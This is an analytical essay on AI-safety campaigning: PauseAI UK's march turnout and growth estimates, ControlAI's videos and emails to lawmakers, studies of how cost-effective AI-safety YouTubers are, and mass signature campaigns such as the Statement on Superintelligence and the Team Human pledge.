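The 300 marchers included supporters of Pull the Plug, which had its own sign-up page, as a commenter on Miller's review of the chapter's year pointed out. The 227 registrations don't include those supporters, so dividing 300 by 227 gives an impossible turnout of 132%. Miller had written that the two groups were present in equal numbers, which would mean about 150 of the marchers were with PauseAI.

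| Protest and count used | Registered with PauseAI | Came | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, the commenter's estimate | more than 100 | about 75 | under 75% |
| June 2025, if "a few dozen" means 40 | more than 100 | 40 | under 40% |
| February 2026, all marchers | 227 | 300 | 132% (not a valid rate) |
| February 2026, PauseAI's half | 227 | 150 | 66% |
| February 2026, if PauseAI's share was 180 | 227 | 180 | 79% |

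The 227 is the most reliable number here, because a website counted it. The 150 is half of an uncertain estimate. Miller later called the 150 a bit low, since PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people had come for both groups. The last row shows the effect of a somewhat higher share. The figures for June 2025 are even less reliable. The commenter put a question mark after the 75, and Transformer later wrote that the protest had attracted "just a few dozen people".

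Even 66% may overstate the share of registered people who turned up, because anyone can join a march without registering. If 30 of PauseAI's 150 marchers had not registered, then only 120 of the 227 people who registered came, or 53%. The problem with the June rate is that up to 60 of the 75 people present were conference delegates, who had already travelled to London and had the protest in their programme. If all 60 went, only about 15 people came from anywhere else. Holding a conference alongside a protest clearly raises turnout, but some of the extra people already volunteer for the movement.

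Perhaps half to three-quarters of those who register for a PauseAI march come to it. That is a high conversion rate for this kind of campaign, which makes sense because people who register for a march on a given Saturday have already decided to go. Most of the losses must come earlier, among people who see the invitation but never register, and there is no count of them.

### Attendance and the seven-month doubling

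Miller wrote in his review that attendance at the chapter's protests had doubled about every seven months, in a "(very) roughly exponential" pattern. The commenter counted again and got about 20 people in November 2023, 20 in May 2024, 40 at what seems to be the June 2025 protest (despite the earlier guess of 75) and 150 in February 2026, leaving out Pull the Plug's half. The commenter didn't think attendance looked like it was doubling every seven months.

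The doubling time between two protests is

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(later attendance ÷ earlier attendance)

Attendance grew from 20 people to 300 in 27 months, which is 3.9 doublings, or one every 6.9 months, as Miller said. Without the partner's marchers, the final count was 150, which gives 2.9 doublings, or one every 9.3 months. PauseAI gained the extra doubling by sharing a march, and could repeat this only by finding a new partner as large as itself each time.

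But the recount weakens the growth estimate less than it seems to. If the calculation starts in May 2024, when attendance was also about 20, growth to 150 took 21 months, a doubling time of 7.2 months. Registrations, which were PauseAI's alone, rose from just over 100 to 227 in eight months, which also gives a doubling time of about seven months. Depending on which of the four or five protests are used, a reasonable estimate could be anywhere from five to nine months.

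Miller accepted that the comments were "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant the seven months to be taken seriously as a specific number, only to show that the protests were growing faster and faster. He also said that a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small because he had been busy and put far less work into it, and that attendance always depends strongly on the work put in. This fits awkwardly with his view that progress in AI will mainly drive the chapter's growth. If one organiser's busy month can interrupt the trend, the trend at least partly reflects how many hours people spent organising.

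Miller uses the trend in a scenario for how the chapter might succeed. In it, protests keep doubling every seven months until AI causes a serious but survivable catastrophe. PauseAI UK then calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a pause. The table extends both versions of the trend from February 2026.

| | All marchers | PauseAI's own |
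|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 300 | 150 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 9.3 months |
| November 2026 | about 710 | about 290 |
| February 2029 | about 10,600 | about 2,200 |
| Reaches one million | December 2032 | end of 2035 |

The commenter chose February 2029 because some forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human experts by then. To reach a million people, a march that month would need to be almost 100 times the size projected from Miller's trend, or about 450 times the size projected from the recount. Nearly all of the million would therefore have to march because of the catastrophe, as in Miller's scenario, so the difference between seven months and nine has little effect on whether that scenario happens.

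The commenter guessed a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance of a big enough catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government would act on the protest, which multiply to 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, because a government that has just seen a catastrophe is much more likely to act, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%. If the government then acted half the time, the combined chance would be 7.5%, fifteen times as high. Miller is right that the last two chances should not be multiplied as if they were independent, but all of these inputs are guesses.

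Miller's other scenario requires 10,000 dedicated volunteers, enough for each member of parliament to hear from a group of about 20 constituents. In mid-2026 the chapter had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and maybe 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Growing from 20 to 10,000 takes nine doublings. Miller put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at 20%, or about 50% if the chapter had ten staff. He would count anyone who gave five hours a month, though, including time at events. If all 100 of the people who fairly reliably come to events were at King's Cross, they made up two-thirds of the 150 people PauseAI had there.

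The autumn protests were an imperfect test of the trend. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners protested outside Downing Street on September 15, after a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Foot wrote that week that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign in recent days, but gave no source and didn't say what they had signed. On November 21, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts attendance at around 1,000 and notes that PauseAI called it its largest rally to date. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

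If the figure of 1,000 is right, the march beat both projections and easily met Miller's goal of doubling February's turnout. Anadolu Ajansı names PauseAI as the only organiser, so the fairer comparison is probably with PauseAI's own 150 marchers in February, in which case turnout would have grown almost sevenfold in nine months. But the march followed the most alarming two months of AI news so far, so the jump doesn't confirm that turnout is doubling steadily. The turnout also suggests that few of September's sign-ups marched. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the lowest number the phrase allows, at most 5% of them did. Signing up during a week of frightening news takes far less commitment than registering for a march.

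### What the marchers agreed on

After the February march, the participants held an assembly. According to da Rui and Fournes, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If that is right, it would be an important result for PauseAI, because it would mean a joint march can win over some of another group's supporters as well as increase turnout on the day.

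An attendee denied it in the comments. The attendee said that people sat at tables of about eight and told each other what worried them about AI. One person from each table read out a summary, usually a list of concerns, and at the end somebody combined the lists. Extinction was on several lists and on the final one, but only because people who already believed in the risk had brought it up. The attendee saw "no convergence on anything" and doubted that anyone had changed their mind. The organisations had agreed on a pause as the march's official demand before it set off.

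The attendee's account is more convincing because it explains how the tables worked, and the procedure did not include agreeing on a demand. Fournes had also announced the agreement before the assembly began. Transformer reported that he told the crowd outside DeepMind that they had all "arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Slowing down is a weaker demand than a pause, and he was describing why people had come, not what they decided later.

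PauseAI's version has some support. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who had come partly as a mother and a creative worker, summed up the march by saying "We were asking for a pause." She is the kind of person da Rui and Fournes have in mind, though she may have held that view when she arrived. Also, one attendee at one table couldn't have heard every conversation. A quick show of hands before and after the assembly would have shown whether it changed people's views.

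Pull the Plug's next actions count against any lasting convergence, at least among its leaders. It called its own march for December 5, 2026, and reused the February march's name, March Against the Machines. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group complains about surveillance, stolen copyright, misinformation and environmental damage, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight, but doesn't mention a pause or extinction.

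The group worked hard on turnout. Its form asked people for their postcode, whether they wanted to march with a bloc such as students, trade unionists or climate campaigners, and which jobs they would take on after the march, from outreach to fundraising. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* also advertised a placard-making evening three days before the march, pay-what-you-can buses, and another assembly afterwards. These efforts are closer to organising than a bare registration page is, because they give newcomers something to do next.

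Both Mills and Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, report that hundreds of people came. They included 35 opponents of a planned data centre in north Devon, who travelled by coach. Extinction Rebellion helped organise the march, Mills reports, and the marchers took the same route from the BBC to Downing Street as PauseAI had two weeks earlier. Neither march has a published number of registrations, so it is impossible to calculate their turnout rates or tell how many people went to both.

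### Whether large protests need small ones first

PauseAI held small protests in London for more than two years before one drew 300 people. People who worry about AI disagree on whether those early protests were necessary, or even helpful.

In one online debate, an organiser of protests in San Francisco argued that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Crowds almost always depend on groundwork, even if they may look spontaneous to spectators. The organiser admitted that the San Francisco protests had stayed at 25 to 40 people, though there were now more locations and better preparation.

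One critic thought that small protests could do harm. Many passers-by would be encountering the idea that AI could kill everyone for the first time, and they might dismiss it as the view of "crazy fringe protestors". They would learn very little from glimpsing a crowd, whereas a flyer can lead to an explanation. AI companies could also encourage people to associate the protesters with vandalism or violence. The critic wanted to raise public awareness first, because a protest can't draw on concern that people don't yet feel. The organiser called the fear of a backfire baseless, but conceded that no good dataset exists on what protests achieve. A volunteer suggested handing out flyers on a busy street and recording the reactions. In the volunteer's experience, a quarter to a half of people were open to the idea of extinction from AI, and the strongest resistance came from those who thought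 social change was impossible.

Another critic said that big protests often start big. The critic had joined protests against an American internet piracy bill and a new railway station in Germany, and didn't remember a long run of tiny demonstrations before either. The critic guessed, without much confidence, that wide coverage in the news and on social media usually comes first. By this reasoning, a movement that stays the same size for many months is unlikely to start growing, so starting early achieves little. Someone replied that southern Germany had already had decades of environmental protest before the protests against the station. The same person said that after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany's strong environmental movement helped bring about mass protests, while almost nothing happened in other countries that had seen the same news.

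London's record partly supports both sides. Attendance stayed at about 20 from November 2023 to May 2024 and grew a great deal afterwards, so a campaign can grow after a flat start. But the largest turnout came in November 2026, after the kind of media coverage that the second critic expects before big protests, and nobody knows how many people would have marched if PauseAI UK had been founded that summer.

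Pull the Plug is the closest thing to a test of the claim that small protests are the only way. It was a few months old in February and had not spent years holding tiny AI protests, yet it supplied nearly half the people at the largest AI march Britain had seen. That is hard to reconcile with the claim. But Lurken had already helped to found Extinction Rebellion, so the new group could draw on experience and contacts that another movement had spent years building.

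## ControlAI and online video: from views to messages to lawmakers

ControlAI, a British non-profit, asks much less of the public than march organisers do. Its supporters can write to a lawmaker about superintelligence from a phone in under a minute. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, which it says would mean significantly slowing down general-purpose AI, so its demand overlaps heavily with an AI pause. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction risk. Its staff brief lawmakers directly, and it uses adverts and videos to encourage the public to write to them.

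### From a video to a lawmaker's inbox

The public route usually starts when a YouTube creator makes a video about AI for their own channel, sometimes for a fee from ControlAI, and asks viewers to follow a link. The link leads to a form that drafts a message to the viewer's representatives and offers a newsletter.

A similar form, the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, takes little effort to use. Visitors type in an address and tick the topics that matter most to them. The form then finds the right officials, drafts an email that visitors can edit, and sends it. Afterwards it supplies a ready-made post for telling friends. ControlAI also writes scripts for people who would rather phone. Callers can use the one in 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* to ask members of the House of Representatives to back a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their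 models.

ControlAI needs other people's channels because few people watch its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the videos on ControlAI's channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

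The creators don't always share ControlAI's view. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously. His viewers may trust him more because of his doubts, but a host with doubts is unlikely to spend ten minutes urging viewers to write to Congress.

### What ControlAI has counted

ControlAI publishes more numbers than PauseAI does. The table combines figures from five sources. The earliest come from Ben and Severin, two volunteers who surveyed groups that newcomers could join. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), by the group's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, covers December 2024 to January 2026. The next row comes from ControlAI's appeal to large donors, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The May figures come from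 *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza, and the last row comes from a comment by Miotti.

| Date | Messages sent | People who sent them | Email subscribers | Lawmakers in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | – | – | – | 31, after meetings with 70 |
| January 2026 | more than 160,000 | more than 30,000 | – | more than 110 |
| Spring 2026 | more than 200,000 | more than 30,000 | 180,000 | 120 |
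| May 5, 2026 | – | – | more than 200,000 | 125 |
| Undated, 2026 | – | – | – | more than 130 |

The number of messages rose by about 40,000 between January and the spring, while the number of people sending them stayed at "more than 30,000". That figure is rounded, so there could be several thousand new senders it doesn't show, but much of the increase probably came from people who had already written. By spring the average sender had sent almost seven messages.

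The number of messages also depends on where the senders live. ControlAI reports more than 195,000 messages on the page about its American work, and lgonza reports a little over 10,000 from Britain. About a quarter of the subscribers are British, so there are roughly 1.3 messages for each American subscriber and 0.2 for each British one. That gap is more than sixfold. Americans have three members of Congress to write to and Britons have one MP, which would explain only a threefold difference.

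ControlAI can also track its audience through later stages of involvement than most groups can. In its appeal to donors, it estimates that its adverts and other content have had about 200 million views in the United States. Around 2,000 supporters have said they will give five minutes a week to small tasks, and dozens have come to its first in-person events. The weekly tasks amount to about 20 minutes a month, well below the three hours that PauseAI UK's core volunteers give. ControlAI has many more supporters than PauseAI, but both groups say they lack the capacity to organise them properly.

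When ControlAI emails the people on its list asking them to contact lawmakers, about 2% do. That is good but not extraordinary, since M+R's typical figure for advocacy emails was 1.4%. On a list of 180,000, 2% is about 3,600 people. If three-quarters of them were American and they were spread evenly over the country's 435 congressional districts, each member of the House would hear from about six people.

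With a budget of $50 million a year, ControlAI expects to reach 2 billion views in the United States and 2 million supporters, or 1,000 views per supporter. It has had about 1,100 American views per subscriber so far, so it is assuming that the next 1.8 million people will be about as easy to recruit as the first 180,000. That seems optimistic, because the people most worried about AI probably signed up first. ControlAI plans to spend about $16 million on adverts, or nearly $9 per new supporter before salaries, compared with M+R's average of $2.81 per new contact.

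According to the appeal, it is also safe to assume that the 2% action rate won't fall by a factor of ten. But if it fell to 0.2%, an email to 2 million people would produce 4,000 actions, hardly more than ControlAI gets now.

### The 17-second video

The best-documented video is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, released on May 30, 2025 by Siliconversations, a fairly unknown YouTube channel. The trick was to email a representative through ControlAI's form, which the video showed took 17 seconds.

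*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (Trazzi, 2025) reports that the video led to more than 2,000 emails when it had 80,000 views or fewer, which is at least one email for every 40 views (2.5%). Trazzi makes AI videos himself and was arguing that funders should judge videos by the actions they produce, so he had a reason to pick a striking case. The figures are still specific enough to be useful.

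The share of viewers who acted was probably lower, because one person could send several of the 2,000 emails. If every sender was American and wrote to three members of Congress, about 670 people took part, or 0.8% of views. Even that is remarkable, because M+R's 1.4% is for people already on a charity's mailing list, and many of these viewers had probably never heard of ControlAI.

There is no published count of how many of them subscribed to the newsletter. ControlAI's overall totals can't be used to estimate it, because the group has about six subscribers for every person who has sent a message, so most subscribers must have joined without sending one.

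British subscribers' 10,000 emails led an estimated five to ten lawmakers to sign ControlAI's statement, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the video's 2,000 emails might have brought in one or two signatures if they had all gone to British lawmakers. But many surely went to Congress, for which ControlAI has no comparable estimate.

ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers, on a video that reached a much larger audience, with 1.4 million views. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations video.

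| What was counted | Views | Messages | Views per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siliconversations video | 80,000 or fewer | more than 2,000 | 40 or fewer |
| Rational Animations video | 1.4 million | well under 2,000 | more than 700 |
| All ControlAI content in the United States | about 200 million | about 195,000 | about 1,000 |

Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations was "relentless" about the emails, making them the whole point of the video, while other creators talk about AI in general and leave a link underneath. This is plausible, but the audiences also differed. A small channel's viewers may be regulars who do what the host asks, whereas a video with 1.4 million views has reached many people who had never seen the channel before. Comparing two videos can't show which explanation is right, but a creator could find out by publishing the same video with two different endings.

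ControlAI hasn't said what it paid for either video. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI channel Species, estimates that a sponsor pays a creator $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, with wide error bars. At that price, 80,000 views would cost $2,400 to $5,600, or $1.20 to $2.80 for each Siliconversations email. The Rational Animations video would cost $42,000 to $98,000, or at least $21 to $49 per email. These are market prices, and ControlAI may have paid much less or nothing. Because sponsors pay for views, the cost of a message depends far more on the share of viewers who act than on the price per view.

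Most other video projects report little beyond view counts. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course for creators, whose fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. Some fellows also started communities that gained more than 100 sign-ups in the first week, but it is unclear how many of the views led to sign-ups. On the funding site Manifund, a former communications director of PauseAI reported 372,000 views on Instagram in a month, 23,000 on YouTube and 21,000 on TikTok. He points viewers to lawmakers' contact details and other ways to help, but does not say how many followed his advice.

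### Counting minutes instead of actions

The most ambitious attempt to compare AI channels measures something else again. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. They measured how many minutes of viewing each channel produced per dollar and adjusted the result for quality:

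quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or a more useful career ahead counts for more. Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys its message, compared with a minute of the average video by Robert Miles, a long-standing AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches the one the rater most wants people to hear.

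Suppose a ten-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, for a total of about 330,000 minutes watched. An audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 and a message score of 0.75 multiply to 1.5, which gives about 500,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $2,500, it produced 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Good channels achieved 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen compared this with two alternatives. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advert would buy about 24 adjusted minutes. Channels that earned money from adverts and sponsors did especially well because the study subtracted their revenue from their costs. It also counted unpaid work at a market wage, so creators couldn't look efficient simply by not paying themselves.

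Several creators disputed their results. Trazzi pointed out that the study had his TikTok viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. Correcting this raised his figure from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality, even at the study's higher estimate of his costs. Miles calculated that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, because it overstated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, which he had made for another channel. Chen replied that the cost figure included the value of Miles's unpaid time. Abramovitch called the work a first pass and said he was happy to take corrections.

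Errors like these can be corrected, but the quality scores are a matter of judgement. The study gave Trazzi's TikTok videos an overall score of 0.1. Trazzi first proposed 2, then settled on 1 after another commenter objected. At 160 minutes per dollar, a score of 0.1 gives him 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, one of the worst results in the field, while a score of 1 gives him 160, one of the best.

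Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted that minutes were the right unit. Someone's hundredth minute of AI videos probably matters far less than the first, so multiplying views by length favours long videos. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel, while the interview show Doom Debates got 1. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a one-minute clip, and that funders are trying to buy engagement, career changes, protests and letters to the government.

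That answer amounts to admitting the main problem for anyone running a campaign, which is that the formula doesn't measure whether viewers did anything. Two videos with the same length, audience and message get the same score even if only one of them sends people to a form. The Siliconversations video would rank low on minutes because so few people saw it. *Stop chasing views*, a guide for creators worried about AI, similarly tells them to judge a video by what its viewers do because of it.

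Trazzi proposed multiplying the score by the number of successful calls to action per view, but he noted that videos that start a years-long career change would then score close to zero. He also says that one interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led to "a lot of people signing up for PauseAI", but he doesn't give a number. His most-watched TikTok clip got 1.4 million views and brought him 11,000 followers, or 0.8% of views. Following an account takes one tap, so the share of viewers who would give a campaign their email address is probably much lower.

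The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, suggested using surveys. In its own studies, the group asked people for their views before and after showing them an article or video. On average, 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did when asked again later. This is a kind of conversion rate, but it measures changes in belief rather than action.

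### What a message does to a lawmaker

The strongest evidence that messages to lawmakers work comes from two experiments on American state legislators. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole studied an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They randomly chose which legislators would get phone calls from constituents who supported the bill, then compared how the two groups voted. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan found that emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill also had a substantial effect on votes.

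Random assignment makes these results much more trustworthy than a campaign's own account of its influence. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the 12-point estimate is imprecise. State legislators also hear from fewer people than members of Congress do, and both bills were about to come to a vote, so legislators had something specific to do. Few would have had much to lose by opposing bullying, while supporting a ban on superintelligence would set them against a rich industry, and many of them think it would help China.

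Whether constituents write their own messages also matters. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices, surveyed staff for *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011). About nine in ten said that individually written emails would have some influence on an undecided lawmaker, but only about half said the same of identical form emails. Staff may overstate how much thoughtful letters sway them, but the gap is large. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians judge mass messages by volume and engagement rather than by their prose, though the survey suggests that they notice when constituents haven't written the messages themselves.

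lgonza reports that 125 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and that about 48.5% of those who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. So, as a rough estimate, a signature took two meetings, or between 1,000 and 2,000 emails from constituents. ControlAI did this with about three staff working on British politicians. The emails may also have had effects that the estimate leaves out, such as making lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting.

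lgonza and a co-author belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They declare this openly. Their estimate for the emails is modest enough that it doesn't look like promotion, but they recommend more funding for ControlAI in strong terms, and the data come largely from the group itself.

It is less clear what a signature shows. The statement's signatories say that others have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority, warn that superintelligence would compromise security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they don't ask for a ban or a pause. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* looked up five randomly chosen MPs who had signed. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on subjects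 such as deepfakes and data centres.

Five is a tiny sample, and some signatories have done more. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign. In March 2026 eleven MPs sponsored an amendment, which ControlAI helped to draft, that would let the government order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The Commons hadn't considered it by May.

### Whether lawmakers need a public behind them

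ControlAI and PauseAI disagree about what holds politicians back. ControlAI's appeal says the main obstacle is a lack of awareness, and that a single honest conversation often wins someone's support. Da Rui and Fournes think even an excellent ControlAI briefing isn't enough unless the politician's voters are pressing her too.

ControlAI's success rate in Britain counts against the most pessimistic version of that view, since nearly half of the lawmakers acted after one meeting. But what they did was easy, and most were backbenchers or members of the Lords, with no power to open negotiations for a treaty. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. Da Rui and Fournes's argument is strongest here, because a minister who agrees with ControlAI still has to answer to everyone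 else they meet.

Critics of that argument say the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model without any public pressure, and they conclude that officials can act when a particular system alarms them. *What AI companies want*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, offers some support for the general idea. In it, Brad Carson, who runs a group that spends money on elections, says more AI bills appeared as concern grew about models such as Mythos and Fable. According to the article, none of the bills was likely to become law that year.

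Da Rui and Fournes could reply that they want a constituency partly to make a policy last after it passes, because a politician who agrees in private can be "pulled quietly back" when the industry pressures her. A government that restricts one model without public pressure can also lift the restriction without it. Restricting one model also requires a government to give up much less than a treaty that binds its own companies for years. So if the critics describe the Fable case correctly, it shows that some restrictions don't require public pressure, but it is little evidence of whether a government would accept a pause without it.

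One commenter on ControlAI's appeal thinks that informing politicians could backfire. The commenter argues that warnings about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and that governments that learn how powerful AI could become may race to build it for military and social control. In the commenter's view, only a movement strong enough to overrule people at the top would be safe. ControlAI's side replied that entrepreneurs and researchers had acted as they usually do, whereas a democratic government spreads its decisions over many people, which should favour caution. That seems too comforting, since democracies have built nuclear weapons. But the commenter's alternative also has a problem, because a campaign can hardly build a mass movement around the danger of superintelligence without politicians hearing about it.

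The British campaign that best fits PauseAI's theory is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005 and demanded a binding climate law. According to lgonza, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. The letters weren't the only reason the campaign succeeded, since climate change was already a familiar issue and the singer Thom Yorke was at the launch. Big Ask supporters sent about 300 letters per MP, compared with about 15 per MP from ControlAI's British supporters so far.

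## Team Human and other mass signature campaigns

Signing a statement takes even less effort than sending a lawmaker an email drafted by a form, so signature campaigns can reach large totals quickly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, three campaigns asked the public to oppose the race to build ever more powerful AI. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The second was Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* pledge, fronted by YouTube creators. The third is MIRI's film and advertising campaign, *Do not accept*.

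| Campaign | Addressed to | What signers give | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | nobody in particular | name and email address | ready-made posts to share |
| Team Human | lawmakers in Washington and Brussels | name, email address, country and postcode | delivery to lawmakers, and a link to further steps |
| *Do not accept* | AI companies | name, email address and town, plus a job title or reason if they like | updates, for those who choose them |

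Everyone who signs gives some contact details and so counts as a sign-up, but the campaign can't necessarily write to them again. On MIRI's *Do not accept*, signers choose whether to get updates. On *Say No To Reckless AI*, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' page for a later declaration, the petition group Ekō sends everyone who signs news of similar campaigns until they opt out. Ekō's method should produce a longer mailing list than MIRI's, but with less willing recipients.

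### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. This is narrower than an AI pause, because companies could keep training general-purpose systems that fell short of superintelligence. The Statement doesn't mention a treaty or set a time limit. Zvi recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's March 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

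Prominent signers disagreed about what they had signed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter called the statement a ban, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. A signature therefore shows that someone accepts the statement, but it is weaker evidence of which law they would support.

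The institute says it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. For that purpose, the names matter more than the total. The signatories included eight Nobel laureates, as well as both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. But the institute also published a running count of everyone who signed.

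| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities | AFP |
| October 22, 2025 | more than 15,000 in total | the institute, on social media |
| about October 31, 2025 | almost 65,000 | the institute's newsletter |
| undated | 71,390, including 5,000 through Ekō | the Statement's website |
| undated | 134,015 | the institute's list of open letters |

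The first row comes from AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the next two from Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose headline rounds up "almost 65,000". About 50,000 people signed in the nine days after the launch, or 5,500 a day. By November 12 supporters were citing more than 100,000 signatures, so about three-quarters of the final total had signed within three weeks. The list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures both before and after the institute added a declaration from March 2026, so either signing had almost stopped by then or the number was not being updated.

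These counts are better than most in this field. The Future of Life Institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the signatures it publishes. Ekō's signatures may be less reliable. plex (2025) tentatively suggested in *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from launch day, that Ekō checked less and protected privacy more. But Ekō supplied only 7% of the 71,390 signatures, so even if half of its signatures were duplicates, the total would fall by just 3.5%.

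It is much harder to estimate what share of the people who saw the Statement signed it. The institute's newsletter had more than 60,000 subscribers when the Statement had almost 65,000 signatures, but the subscribers and signers were mostly different people. At M+R's typical response rate of 1.4% for an advocacy email, one message to the whole list would bring about 840 signatures. Nearly all the other signers must have come through news coverage, celebrities' posts, friends or videos. Siliconversations, whose 17-second trick had produced so many emails for ControlAI, also made a video about the Statement, but the newsletter doesn't give the number of people who signed because of it.

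According to Zvi, the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position, which would be roughly 170 million American adults. The Statement has 134,015 signatures, or about one for every 1,300 of those adults, and fewer if signers in other countries are excluded. Most of those 170 million people probably never saw the Statement, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many would have refused to sign.

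The institute asked people who had signed to spread the word. A page called *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* offers ready-made posts for social media and a template to which organisations can add their logo. Requests like this can enlarge a campaign, though usually by a limited amount. If each signer brings in r others on average, and each of those does the same, then

total signatures = people who signed without being asked by another signer ÷ (1 − r)

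100,000 such signers become 125,000 if r is 0.2 and 200,000 if r is 0.5. The campaign keeps growing by itself only when r gets close to 1, and the slowdown after the first few weeks suggests r was well below that.

Sharing also brings in more signatures rather than leading signers to harder tasks. If the institute could email all 134,015 signers and 1.4% wrote to lawmakers when asked, a single message would produce about 1,900 letters. People who had just signed might well respond at a higher rate. There is no public figure for how many signers later wrote to a politician, joined a group or gave money.

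### Team Human and its 300 million subscribers

The Team Human pledge followed the attention that Jacob Coxon's resignation set off in September 2026. *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies had added to that attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The pledge's website uses those calls to argue that if the companies say they can't stop alone, governments have to arrange for them to stop together.

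The pledge says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The longer plan on the site also backs the Statement's demand that nobody build AI smarter than humans until scientists and the public agree. Asking people to sign only the milder version makes sense, since more Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted to slow AI down than to stop it.

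The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Signers also give a postcode, which the campaign uses to send each signature to the person's own representative. This is an advantage over the Statement, because a member of Congress can ignore 134,015 people scattered around the world much more easily than a few hundred who live in her district.

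Creators with "300M+ subscribers" lead the campaign, according to its site. That number is the sum of their channels' subscriber counts. The 21 largest channels listed total 276 million, including 83 million for Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos. Team Human displays the subscriber total prominently but does not show a signature total, so nobody outside the campaign can calculate its conversion rate.

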